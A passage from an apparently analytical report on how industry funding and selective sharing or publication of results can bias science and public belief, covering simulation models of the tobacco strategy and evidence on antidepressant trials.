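The simulations ran for 400 rounds. When the company was the only funder, scientists quickly moved away from the truth, and if their methods were very diverse, the company could convince them of the false hypothesis. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto had not expected this. They conclude that a company can bias a scientific community even if it knows nothing about the scientists at the start.

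The company needs scientists whose results usually favour it, and there are more of them when methods vary more. Suppose each scientist's method has its own probability of producing a result that supports the true hypothesis, and these probabilities follow a bell curve around 0.55. With a standard deviation of 0.02, fewer than one scientist in 100 uses a method that usually supports the false hypothesis. With a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16 in 100 do, and with 0.1, about 31 in 100 do.

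This version of the bias can arise even when merit isn't rewarded. The scientists have no students and gain no prestige, but those without funding produce nothing, so a company that controls the funding determines which results are produced. In Holman and Bruner's model, unfunded researchers keep working, which makes it harder for the company to bias the evidence.

The paper sets the learning rate, α, at 1.05, although it is normally between 0 and 1. In the rule as written, the old estimate has a weight of 1 − α, which here is −0.05, so the company would judge a scientist almost entirely on her latest result. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto say that the learning rate seems to affect only how quickly the model settles, and that it needs further study. Until someone studies it, their model is better evidence that a company can manage without advance knowledge than of how strong the bias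 would be.

### The case for lotteries

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also tested a funder that chooses scientists at random. When this was the only funder, scientists usually found the truth, though less reliably as their methods became more diverse. When the company also funded research, scientists took longer on average to agree on the truth, and in some runs they never did. To push them to the wrong conclusion, the company needed their methods to be more diverse than when it was the only funder.

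Random funding weakened industrial selection but didn't remove it. Its advantage over the selective policy is that the agency doesn't need to know who has taken industry money. A company can make its favoured scientists more productive, but higher productivity doesn't improve their chances in a fair draw.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest that lotteries might therefore work much better than grants awarded by merit. This is plausible, but they did not simulate a merit-based agency, so the comparison relies on Holman and Bruner's results from a different model. The random funder also adds research that the company did not choose. Giving every scientist the same small grant would do that too and might work just as well.

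In most actual proposals for lotteries, reviewers first reject weak applications, and a draw then decides among the rest. The screening could let the bias back in. If reviewers judge applicants partly by how much they have published, scientists with industry money will reach the draw more often, just as they passed the 75-trial threshold more often in Holman and Bruner's model. Judging only the proposed study would avoid this, unless reviewers had already come to regard the company's preferred method as standard. In 1985, reviewers might well have thought an application to count extra heartbeats sounder than one for a long and costly survival trial.

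Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto propose awarding grants by lottery, but they want someone to model the drawbacks before any agency commits to one. They also acknowledge that merit might be the better basis for grants if commercial interests played no part in research.

### Looking for selection in real research

Later work has mostly extended the idea to new settings. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, uses a different kind of model, in which scientists exchange arguments across a network. In one form of influence, industry steers them towards experiments that are unlikely to be informative. Schöppl concludes that industry remains a plausible threat even under highly optimistic assumptions. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that industrial selection could also distort research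 on technology companies, because funded scientists publish more, win promotion and gain prestige for their methods.

The 2026 study of social media research contains some of the data needed to check this. For each of 1,210 authors, Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted the years of funding from or collaboration with each company, then added up the counts. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Some concentration was inevitable, since only 21% of the authors had any tie that required disclosure, but a few had very long relationships with industry. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had ties. Articles with ties had about twice the impact of the others, on measures that included citations and news coverage.

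Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would other processes. Companies may approach scientists who are already famous, and scientists with industry ties may write more influential papers because they have access to better data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the prominence or the industry ties came first. They also can't tell whether companies choose scientists with suitable interests or change the interests of those they fund.

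The second question has a fairly direct test. Scientists who receive company funding should already differ from their colleagues before the first payment if companies select them, and start to differ afterwards if the money changes them. Holman and Bruner made this comparison for Morganroth, using his papers from 1978 and 1986. Repeating it for a whole field would require a record of who received money and when, and in social media research the public record is poor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public sources with the CVs of the journal editors in their sample, and found that the public sources revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

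## Tobacco: sharing only the favourable part of independent research

The heart-drug companies paid for the research that helped them. In the 1950s, American tobacco companies also used research they had not paid for, sharing sound studies by independent scientists that happened to find no link between smoking and cancer. Weatherall and colleagues use the term "selective sharing" for passing on only the favourable part of independent research. Their model of it, published online in 2018 and in print in 2020, adds an audience and a propagandist to Zollman's community of honest scientists. The audience relies on the scientists, and the propagandist sends it only real results.

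### The committee and its pamphlet

In December 1952, *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton" about the growing evidence against cigarettes. The next year, doctors at the Sloan-Kettering hospital in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours, and national newspapers and magazines covered the finding. The heads of six large tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, and in December 1953 they agreed to use science to counter the evidence against cigarettes.

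Their new organisation, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC), announced itself on 4 January 1954 with a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954). It ran in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. It opened by calling the case against smoking a "theory" publicised by experiments with mice. The committee's official purpose was to support research on tobacco and health. In the same year, it published a pamphlet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, and sent it to almost 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The pamphlet emphasised the findings that suited the industry and questioned the others.

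The committee could find independent studies that found no link between smoking and cancer because smoking makes cancer more likely but not certain. Many smokers never get cancer, and some people who never smoked do, so a well-run study will sometimes miss the link. According to Zocalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion*, dozens of good studies have found no link between tobacco and cancer, while hundreds have found one.

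Weatherall and colleagues take most of this history from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who call the whole campaign the Tobacco Strategy. Its other main part was funding new studies and publishing only the favourable ones. Oreskes and Conway argue that the strategy worked, but this is hard to establish from history alone. Smoking was part of everyday life, including among doctors and legislators, and the industry gave a lot of money to politicians, so public opinion and the law might have changed slowly even without the pamphlets. In a simulation, researchers can remove the propagandist, keep everything else the same and see what changes.

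### A propagandist with no data of its own

The scientists in the model choose between A and B and share their results honestly, as in Zollman's model. In the tobacco case, A would be something like continuing to smoke, and B would be giving up cigarettes.

Policy makers are agents who stand for officials and the public. They update their beliefs on other people's evidence but gather none themselves and influence nobody. They start out doubting B, with credences drawn at random between 0 and 0.5 (0.25 on average). Each one hears directly from k of the K scientists.

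The propagandist sees the results of all K scientists. In every round, it forwards all the spurious results, those studies of B with more failures than successes, to every policy maker. It never alters a result, and it has no contact with the scientists, so it does not affect their work. Each policy maker then updates on everything she has received that round, without correcting for the propagandist's selection.

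Weatherall and colleagues found that in many settings the scientists all reached the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the falsehood. Without the propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

The model fits the pamphlet only loosely. Its propagandist never questions the unfavourable studies, but the TIRC did. Also, a study in the model helps the propagandist only if B does worse in it, whereas many of the studies the industry publicised had found no link.

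### Working through the contest

A calculation that is not in the paper shows why the propagandist can win. It uses the paper's rules, with p_B = 0.55, n = 10, K = 20 and all 20 scientists already testing B.

To update her odds that B is better, a policy maker needs only each study's surplus of successes over failures. Each point of surplus multiplies the odds by about 1.22, so she can add up the surpluses of all the studies she receives.

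- An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a surplus of +1. A policy maker who hears k scientists directly gets +k from them in an average round.
- About 26.2% of studies have 4 successes or fewer, so the 20 scientists produce about 5.2 spurious results a round. These have 3.0 more failures than successes on average. Together, they give the propagandist a surplus of −15.8 a round.

The average change is k − 15.8, where k is the number of scientists the policy maker hears. If she hears 10 of the 20, the average change is 10 − 15.8 = −5.8, which multiplies her odds by about 0.31. If she starts with a credence of 0.25 and every round is average, her credence falls to 0.09 after one round, 0.03 after two and 0.01 after three. If nobody had forwarded anything to her, it would have risen to 0.71, 0.95 and 0.99. The average change is positive only if she hears at least 16 of the 20 scientists.

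Single rounds vary widely by chance. By a rough estimate, a third of them would still move her towards B, so the averages describe the trend over many rounds, not what happens to each policy maker.

Meanwhile, the same studies lead the scientists to the truth. In a cycle, each scientist sees three studies a round (her own and two neighbours'), with an average combined surplus of 3. If she started from even odds, her credence in B would pass 0.99 after about eight average rounds. By then, the policy maker's credence in B would have dropped to about 0.00003.

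### The tug of war

Weatherall and colleagues describe this contest as a tug of war between science and industry over public belief. On average, a policy maker's credence B in one round depends on her credence in the round before:

B(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t)

Y_S, the effect of the scientists a policy maker hears, is always greater than 1, and Y_P, the effect of the propagandist, is always less than 1. If their product is below 1, the propagandist has the stronger effect. The average policy maker starts at 0.25, so the propagandist had the stronger effect in any simulation where the average ends below that figure.

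The paper's appendix derives both quantities by assuming that each scientist gets the average result and that the propagandist gets the average number of spurious results, each of average strength. The surpluses above rest on the same assumptions. According to the appendix, a policy maker's current belief can also influence which side is winning. This seems to come from an approximation, acknowledged in the paper, that holds her credence fixed while she works through a round's studies. Working in odds requires no such approximation, and the average pull has the same direction whatever she believes. The fraction of scientists testing B doesn't change the direction either, because halving it halves the evidence on both sides.

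### Counting the same study twice

A policy maker who hears from 10 of the 20 scientists already sees about half of the results the propagandist shares. When one of those scientists gets a spurious result, she hears about it from the scientist and again from the propagandist, and updates her beliefs both times, as if the reports came from separate studies.

Weatherall and colleagues regard this double counting as a feature of the model, because repetition often does make evidence more persuasive. One of the experiments that Zollman reviewed gives them some support, since people in it failed to discount information that reached them more than once. But an ideal reasoner would not double count, so they also ran the simulations without it. The results were similar in kind, but the propagandist was less effective, especially against policy makers who heard from many scientists.

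The worked example depends on double counting more than that summary suggests. If the policy maker counts each study once, the propagandist can only add the spurious results of the 10 scientists the policy maker doesn't hear from directly. Those results have a surplus of −7.9, against +10 from the scientists she does hear from, so she moves slowly towards the truth. Her break-even point falls from 15.8 scientists to 8.8. A policy maker who hears from only five scientists is misled either way, with an average surplus of −10.8 a round if she double counts and −6.9 if she doesn't.

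So double counting decides the outcome for people who follow about half of the research, but makes little difference to people who follow only a small part of it, as most officials and members of the public presumably do.

### When the propagandist loses

The simulations covered communities of 4 to 50 scientists, studies of 1 to 1,000 trials and values of p_B from 0.51 to 0.7, in both cycles and complete networks. Policy makers listened to as few as one scientist or as many as all of them. Weatherall and colleagues averaged the results for each setting over 1,000 runs, excluding those in which the scientists themselves reached the wrong answer. These were never more than 10% of the total.

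Policy makers did better when they heard from more scientists, when B's advantage was larger and when studies were bigger. The next table, which is also not in the paper, applies the same arithmetic to a community of 20 scientists.

| p_B | Trials per study (n) | Spurious results per round | Scientists a policy maker must hear to break even | The same, if she counts no study twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
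| 0.51 | 10 | 7.1 | more than 20 | 17.0 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 5.2 | 15.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

When p_B is 0.51, the propagandist misleads a policy maker who double counts, even if she hears from every scientist. When p_B is 0.7, a policy maker who hears from only one scientist is not misled on average. Weatherall and colleagues think medicine is closer to the first case, because human bodies vary so much that studies of people often give conflicting results.

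Larger studies also protect the public, and at n = 100 they do so mainly by strengthening the honest evidence. An average study then has 10 more successes than failures, compared with 1 at n = 10, so two scientists are enough to outweigh everything the propagandist sends. The explanation in the paper's main text is that larger studies give the propagandist fewer spurious results to work with. There are about half as many at n = 100 as at n = 10, but each is about twice as strong, with 6.1 more failures than successes on average. The total surplus of failures the propagandist shares therefore hardly changes (16.4 a round, compared with 15.8 at n = 10). The propagandist runs short of spurious results only when studies are much larger. At n = 1,000, it would wait more than 50 rounds on average for each one.

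According to the appendix, which describes both effects, a moderate increase in study size can raise the share of spurious results. With p_B = 0.55, the share rises from 20% at n = 2 to 26% at n = 10, because very small studies often end in a tie. When B's advantage is only 0.001, the share rises across the whole range of study sizes in the paper.

### Why more science can help the propagandist

In the model, a larger scientific community is often no harder to misrepresent. A policy maker has limited time and hears from the same k scientists however many others there are. The propagandist hears from all of them, so every new scientist gives it more spurious results to share.

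With p_B = 0.55 and n = 10 as before, a policy maker who hears 10 scientists drifts towards the truth in a community of 12, but away from it in a community of 13 or more. In a community of 50, the propagandist's pull on her is about four times as strong as that of her 10 scientists. Weatherall and colleagues note one exception to this pattern. The size of a community also affects how quickly it reaches agreement, which can work in the policy makers' favour.

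With a propagandist present, the simulated policy makers also did worse when a community divided the same number of trials into smaller studies. Without one, they reached accurate beliefs whether the studies were small or large. Suppose the community can run 100 trials a round. By the same arithmetic as before, a policy maker who hears from half the scientists has an average surplus of −2.9 a round if ten scientists run 10 trials each, and +3.0 if two scientists run 50 each.

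Weatherall and colleagues therefore advise funding agencies to pay for a few very large studies rather than many small ones. They also want universities to stop judging scientists by how many papers they publish, since this rewards running small studies and publishing often. Small studies do less damage when nobody selects among them, because a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can detect the spurious ones. But a propagandist shows the public the spurious results without the rest.

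This advice is in tension with the remedies for industrial selection. Spreading small grants evenly among scientists would make it harder for a company to promote the scientists it favours, but would also produce many small studies for a propagandist to choose from. The paper's suggestion that scientists run small studies separately and combine them before publishing might meet both needs, because it would leave no single spurious result to quote.

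### Long debates

In Zollman's model, a slow debate helps scientists by giving them time to recover from misleading early results. When a propagandist is present, the same delay can harm the public.

Each run ends when every scientist has a credence above 0.99 in B, and the result is what the policy makers believe at that point. Weatherall and colleagues compared the slow cycle with the fast complete network in two settings. Policy makers did better when the scientists formed a cycle in the setting with p_B = 0.7 and n = 20, but better when they formed a complete network in the setting with p_B = 0.55 and n = 5.

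The surpluses show why. In the first setting, an average study has a surplus of +8, while the propagandist's surplus is −0.05 for each scientist in the community. A policy maker is better off after every round, so a long debate is good for her. In the second setting, an average study has a surplus of +0.5, and the propagandist's is −0.71 for each scientist. Even a policy maker who hears everyone is worse off after each round if she double counts, so she loses less if the debate ends sooner.

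The benefit of a quick consensus depends on the rule that a run stops once the scientists agree. Weatherall and colleagues accept that if the scientists went on testing B and the propagandist went on forwarding results, policy makers would eventually become certain of one option or the other, however quickly the scientists had agreed. Real scientists often do stop testing a question once they have settled it, which would cut off the supply of new spurious results, but a company could still send out the old ones again. The finding therefore supports a warning about long debates more strongly than it supports the idea that the public is safe after a short one.

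### What a simulation can explain

Weatherall and colleagues argue that their model shows the Tobacco Strategy can work, even on people who update on all the evidence they receive. They also argue that the model, together with Oreskes and Conway's research, gives strong reasons to believe that the strategy was an important cause of the long delay between the medical discovery and the changes in regulation and public attitudes.

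Philosophers often say that such simple models give "how-possibly" explanations, which show only that something could happen. Weatherall and colleagues reject this description of their own work and prefer "how-potentially", the term that Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor used. They say their model lies between a bare possibility and a realistic account of what happened. They already know from the historical record that the industry selected and publicised favourable research, and they use the simulation to answer "what if" questions, such as what the public would have believed without the propagandist.

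Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, take a much stricter view. They were writing about Zollman's model, but their argument applies to the whole family of models, including the propagandist model. They think that showing something is possible may be worth nothing. They illustrate this with a spoof by Paul Pfleiderer, a model of human drinking that leaves out liver disease, drunk driving, lost jobs and other "distortions", and proves that it is best to drink alcohol all day long. The result holds in some imaginable world but is no use for understanding alcohol in ours.

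Frey and Šešelja argue that a simple model of science is only a tool for exploring ideas until its results are shown to hold both when its parameter values change and when more realistic assumptions replace the simplifying ones. They also want modellers to base those values on real data where they can.

Frey and Šešelja's own example shows how these tests can change an explanation. In the 1950s, doctors dropped the hypothesis that bacteria cause stomach ulcers after a large but flawed study found no bacteria in the stomach. Researchers revived it in the 1980s, and it turned out to be right. Zollman had suggested that the flawed result spread too widely. Frey and Šešelja rebuilt his model so that the better theory gradually becomes more successful, then looked for runs that, like the history, had everyone pursuing the wrong theory for less than a third of the time. They found 21,705 such runs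 among about 310,000 with a cycle, but only 1,802 among a similar number with a complete network. If wide sharing had been the cause, such runs should have been common in the complete network. They concluded that a more likely cause was scientists' lack of caution, or a lack of criticism between the two camps.

Other philosophers take positions in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Conor Mayo-Wilson and Kevin Zollman hold that simulations can serve as thought experiments, which need plausible assumptions but not always a comparison with data. The encyclopedia also lists several authors who insist on such a comparison before anyone uses a model to explain real events or advise on science policy. Šešelja argues elsewhere that exploratory models are valuable in their own right, for what they teach about scientific rationality. Pesonen thinks their main use at present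 is to help people develop concepts and reasoning skills.

The propagandist model does fairly well on Frey and Šešelja's first test, since the main trends held across the settings that Weatherall and colleagues tried. There is less evidence on the second test, but the results held when double counting was removed and when the policy makers heard from different scientists. Schöppl objected that the two-armed bandit oversimplifies scientific inquiry, and offers an alternative model that provides a more demanding check. In it, 30 scientists exchange arguments about a hypothesis connected to nine pieces of evidence. Any piece that bears on the hypothesis is more likely to be helpful than misleading, but some turn out misleading by chance. A quarter of the agents work for industry and share only the misleading pieces, all of which are true.

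Between steps 10 and 50 of the simulation, the industry agents roughly doubled the community's average error. That average included their own beliefs, so it somewhat overstates the harm to everyone else. The effect is temporary in this model because there are only nine facts to learn, repeating one of them adds nothing, and the other scientists eventually find the rest. Sharing selected truths can mislead careful reasoners in the bandit model too, but there the damage can last because honest research keeps generating new spurious results for as long as it continues.

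Neither model is calibrated to the tobacco case. Calibrating them would require estimating how much of the research a typical doctor saw in the 1950s, what share of the studies favoured the industry and how many of those favourable studies reached her through the committee. The results are sensitive to these numbers. In the table above, raising p_B from 0.55 to 0.60 lowers the break-even point from 16 scientists to 5.

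Another difficulty with the historical claim is that regulation might have come slowly even without the pamphlets, because people liked smoking and the industry had political influence. The model includes neither. It shows that selected evidence could have been enough to keep the public misinformed without either factor, but not that the public would have changed its mind sooner if the pamphlets had never gone out. Comparing doctors who received the 1954 pamphlet with similar doctors who did not would give better evidence on that question than further simulations.

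## Tobacco: running many small studies and publishing the favourable ones

Weatherall and colleagues call the other part of the Tobacco Strategy "biased production". The companies paid for new research, through their own scientists or through grants, and published only the favourable results. Weatherall and colleagues use their second model to test whether this practice can mislead the public even when every study is sound.

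### A propagandist that runs its own studies

The scientists and policy makers behave as in the first model, but the propagandist can now run a limited number of its own trials of B. The propagandist uses the same methods as the scientists, and B succeeds at the same rate in its trials as in theirs, unlike in the DES model, where the company's results were shifted in its favour. The propagandist then publishes only the studies in which B failed more often than it succeeded. Weatherall and colleagues point out that researchers often leave results unpublished, and that not everyone considers this especially unethical.

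How well this works depends on how the propagandist divides its trials among studies. Suppose it can run 1,000 trials and p_B is 0.55. If it runs 1,000 studies of one trial each, B will fail in about 450 of them. The propagandist publishes those and hides the other 550, so B appears never to work. If it runs one study of 1,000 trials instead, the chance that B fails more often than it succeeds is less than one in a thousand, so the propagandist will almost certainly have nothing to publish. Weatherall and colleagues describe both extremes, but the figures for p_B = 0.55, here and in the table, are this report's own illustrative calculations.

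| Trials per study | Number of studies | Studies that favour A, on average | Surplus of failures over successes in those studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 450 | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 26 | 79 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.01 |

If the propagandist published everything, the same 1,000 trials would show a surplus of about 100 successes, however it divided them into studies. Splitting a study never hurts the propagandist and usually helps, because successes and failures within one study offset each other. When they fall in separate studies, the propagandist can hide the successes and publish the failures.

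The simulated policy makers give every trial the same weight, whatever the size of the study it came from. Many one-patient studies therefore sway them, though a real doctor would be unlikely to change her prescriptions on such evidence. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that a propagandist should run the smallest studies it can get away with.

### Budgets, study sizes and the number of scientists

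In the simulations, the propagandist's budget was between that of one scientist and that of the whole community. Larger budgets misled policy makers more. As with selective sharing, policy makers did better when they heard from more scientists and when B's advantage was larger.

In one setting, ten scientists ran ten-trial studies with p_B = 0.55, and each policy maker heard from five of them. The propagandist also ran ten-trial studies, and the more it ran, the less the policy makers believed the truth. The surplus arithmetic from the first model gives a rough estimate of how many studies the propagandist needs. Five scientists contribute an average surplus of +5 a round. Each ten-trial study the propagandist runs contributes −0.79 on average, counting the hidden ones as zero, so it needs seven studies a round to outweigh the scientists. If it could run single-trial studies, it would need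 only 12 trials, two more than one scientist runs in a round.

In another setting, the propagandist had 50 trials and the policy makers heard from all ten scientists. The propagandist misled them most when it split the trials into tiny studies, and misled nobody when it ran a few larger ones. Fifty single-trial studies let it share an average of 22.5 more failures than successes each round, which outweighs the scientists' average surplus of 10 successes. Five ten-trial studies give it an average surplus of only 4 failures.

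Adding scientists helps policy makers in this model. Under selective sharing, a larger community often gave the propagandist more spurious results to pass on, but here the propagandist has to produce its own. Weatherall and colleagues call the benefit unequivocal, though it presumably depends on policy makers hearing from some of the added scientists. If each policy maker still heard from the same five scientists, the average balance of evidence in a round would not change.

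### Which tobacco strategy works better

Weatherall and colleagues argue that selectively sharing other scientists' results is often a better strategy than producing research, especially when the scientific community is large and the problem is hard or the studies are small. Such a community produces many spurious results on its own, and a company can pass them on cheaply. Its own research may be expensive, fail to produce the results the company wants, and be dismissed because of who paid for it.

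The simulations don't include prices or suspicion, so the points about cost and exposure rest on general knowledge. In medicine, for example, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, puts the average cost of a late-stage clinical trial at $35 million.

The ranking by effect alone depends on how small the company's studies can be. When 20 scientists run ten-trial studies with p_B = 0.55, a propagandist who shares their spurious results gets a surplus of −15.8 a round without running any trials. To match that with its own ten-trial studies, the company would have to run about 200 trials a round, as many as the whole community. With single-trial studies, it would need only about 35.

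Biased production also works in some cases where selective sharing doesn't. If a policy maker already hears from every scientist and counts each study only once, a propagandist who forwards the scientists' results tells her nothing new, but a company's own studies are new to her. And if the scientists all run very large studies, few of their results will favour the company by chance, so a propagandist has almost nothing to forward, but the company can still run small studies of its own.

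### What drug companies published and what they told the regulator

To see whether real companies select results in this way, researchers need a list of all the studies, including unpublished ones. The FDA has such a list for drugs whose makers seek approval in the United States, because they must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to it. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the FDA's files with the medical journals for two groups of antidepressants.

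The older group of antidepressants, approved between 1987 and 2002, had 74 trials. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (Ioannidis, 2008) reports that the FDA judged 38 of them positive and that journals published all but one of those. Only 11% of the remaining trials were published in a form that agreed with the FDA's verdict. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that 23 of the 74 trials were never published, and that the drugs' benefits were 10% to 41% smaller, depending on the drug, in the FDA's data than in the journals.

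The newer group, approved between 2008 and 2013, had 30 trials. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 negative ones. One of these drugs, vilazodone, had seven trials in the FDA's files, two positive and five negative. Only the two positive ones were published, so a doctor who relied on journals would have seen only positive results.

This is close to the mechanism in the model, but its effect was milder, because in both the newer and older drugs selection exaggerated a real benefit rather than making a worse treatment look better. Across the newer drugs, the average advantage over placebo was 0.24 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. The gap for the older drugs was twice as large, at 0.10. Two trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, failed in the FDA's judgement but appeared in a journal with statistically significant results,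 so selection did not always mean hiding whole studies.

The bias may also be unusually large for antidepressants. Turner and colleagues note that similar comparisons for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs found a smaller bias of the same kind.

### Selective publication and other routes

Systematic reviews cover many more drugs, but they make it harder to identify the cause. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on how well a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. They did no worse on standard checks for bias, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received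 which treatment.

Selective publication would produce this pattern, because a sound study passes those checks even if the company has hidden four others. Choosing a weak rival drug, or testing only drugs that already look promising, would produce it too. Cochrane also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others, which suggests that some of the bias lies in how companies describe their findings.

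A high success rate may therefore mean little on its own. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone, but some of those companies may have had good drugs.

Oostrom separated these explanations by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole dataset, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial. Oostrom found that companies do tend to test their drugs against weaker ones, but this can't explain the effect, because the trials being compared tested the same drugs. Differences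 in dose, trial length and patient characteristics explained almost none of it, though that estimate is imprecise.

Oostrom concludes that selective publication explains most of the sponsorship effect. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in the dataset, which suggests that researchers ran about four trials for every one whose results are visible. Oostrom assumed that the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones whose results are known. Adding them shrank the sponsorship effect by about 50% or 90%, depending on which trials are assumed to have hidden counterparts. The evidence for selective publication is strong, but how much of the effect it explains remains a rough guess.

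A more recent review of 2,725 trials, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023), found weaker evidence for medicine as a whole, with no clear overall effect of commercial funding. The best estimate was a 5% exaggeration of the treatment's benefit, with a confidence interval from a 15% exaggeration to a 6% understatement. In the studies that assessed whether the funder could have influenced the trial, a high risk of influence was associated with a 12% exaggeration. A project called COMFIT is combining the data from such studies. Its preliminary estimate, in an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, is a 10% exaggeration in commercially funded trials.

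These numbers are consistent with selective publication, but they make it unlikely that the antidepressant results hold for every kind of drug. The funder's control over a trial seems to matter more than the funding.

Some philosophers doubt that "funding bias" is a useful idea. Roig-Loscertales (2025), in *¿Hay un sesgo de financiación en la investigación biomédica?*, argues that a bias needs an identified mechanism and evidence that it distorts results, and that industry funding has neither. This is a fair objection to treating all industry influence as one bias, since hiding trials and choosing weak comparison treatments are different practices. For antidepressants, though, the FDA's files show both the mechanism and the size of its effect.

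### Small studies and trial registration

A company can make its own studies as small as it likes, but a propagandist who relies on other people's research needs scientists to run small ones. Academic rewards encourage this through the pressure to publish often. Weatherall and colleagues also point to the preference for positive results over null ones and to the shortage of money, both of which favour several cheap studies over one large one. They cite Smaldino and McElreath (2016), who analysed 60 years of behavioural research and found that studies had become little better at detecting real effects despite repeated calls for improvement. Weatherall and colleagues want scientists to get more credit for one large study with a null result than for many small ones with surprising results.

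The same rewards may help companies that produce their own evidence. If small studies are normal in a field, a company's small studies will probably attract less suspicion.

Since 2005, many leading medical journals have refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law also requires researchers to report the results of many trials. Readers can now often discover that a trial took place even if its results were never published.

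Reporting has improved since then. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after 2005, though other rules and attitudes were changing at the same time. The share of negative antidepressant trials reported accurately rose from 11% in Turner and colleagues' older group to 47% in their newer one. All 22 of the newer trials listed with a registry number appeared in a journal, while six of the eight without one did not. But five of those six were the vilazodone trials, so the difference may have more to do with one drug than with registration. Exaggeration was also smaller in the newer group, perhaps partly because its trials were larger, with a median of about 440 patients compared with 148. Hiding a large trial usually distorts the average less because its result tends to be closer to the true effect.

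Many trial results are still missing. Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of trials comply with the US reporting law, and notes that by 2020 the authorities had never fined anyone for breaking it. Many antidepressants in use today were approved before the rules existed, so doctors still rely partly on the older, more biased evidence.

The rules also cover only clinical trials, but companies fund many other kinds of research. In nutrition, *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* reports that the odds of a favourable conclusion were 16 times higher in papers with industry ties, after adjusting for study design and quality. We can't tell from this comparison how many unfavourable studies went unpublished, and without a register nobody can easily count them.

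Even if every trial were registered, companies could still test their drug against a weak rival or run small trials. Registration would also not prevent selective sharing, because a propagandist who picks from published research has no results of its own to hide.

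## Would an audience that knows about the selection still be misled?

According to Weatherall and colleagues, the Tobacco Strategy works even on policy makers who "rationally update on all evidence available to them". But the simulated policy makers overlook the evidence that a propagandist chose the results it sent them. They treat studies sent by a tobacco company as they would treat the same studies picked at random by a librarian. Economists call this mistake selection neglect. If the propaganda works only because of this mistake, the models support the weaker and less surprising claim that selected evidence misleads people who overlook the selection.

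### Five studies out of twenty

Suppose scientists have run 20 studies of B with ten trials each, and a company sends a reader the five that favour A. Those five had 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 successes. As in the tobacco model, B works either 55% or 45% of the time, and the reader starts with even odds. (The calculations that follow are illustrative arithmetic and do not come from the paper.)

A reader who ignores the selection counts 14 more failures than successes. Her odds that A is better grow by a factor of 1.22 with each extra failure, so they reach about 17 to 1.

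A second reader knows that there are 20 studies and that the company sends every study that favours A. She treats the five studies in the same way, but she also draws a conclusion about the other 15:

1. Each of them must have had at least 5 successes, or the company would have sent it.
2. A ten-trial study has at least 5 successes 74% of the time if B is better and 50% of the time if B is worse.
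3. Each missing study therefore multiplies her odds that B is better by 0.738/0.496, or 1.49. This is almost exactly the effect of seeing a study with 6 successes.
4. Fifteen missing studies multiply the odds by about 396. Dividing by the 17 from the studies she did see leaves about 24 to 1 for B.

So the same five studies lead the two readers to opposite conclusions. If both had started with a credence of 0.25 in B, like the average policy maker in the model, the first would have ended at 0.02 and the second at 0.89.

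The second reader still learns less than she would from seeing all 20 studies, which would typically bring her odds on B to about 90 to 1 if B is better. But over many rounds, the company's mailings would move her towards the truth about two-thirds as fast as a complete report would, so the company would do better to send her nothing.

### What the reader has to know

The second reader needs to know both how many studies exist and how the company chose among them. The table shows how much her conclusion depends on these two facts.

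| What the reader believes about the five studies | Where they move her from even odds |
|---|---|
| They are the only studies | 17 to 1 for A |
| Somebody picked them at random from 20 | 17 to 1 for A |
| The company sent every study that favoured A, out of 10 | 2.3 to 1 for A |
| The company sent every study that favoured A, out of 12 | About even |
| The company sent the five worst results for B, out of 20 | 5 to 1 for B |
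| The company sent every study that favoured A, out of 20 | 24 to 1 for B |
| The company sent every study that favoured A, out of 30 | 1,300 to 1 for B |

A reader who doesn't know the total can't tell which row applies. If she thinks totals of 10 and 20 studies are equally likely, the five studies shift her odds only to about 1.7 to 1 in favor of B, so she learns very little from them but isn't misled.

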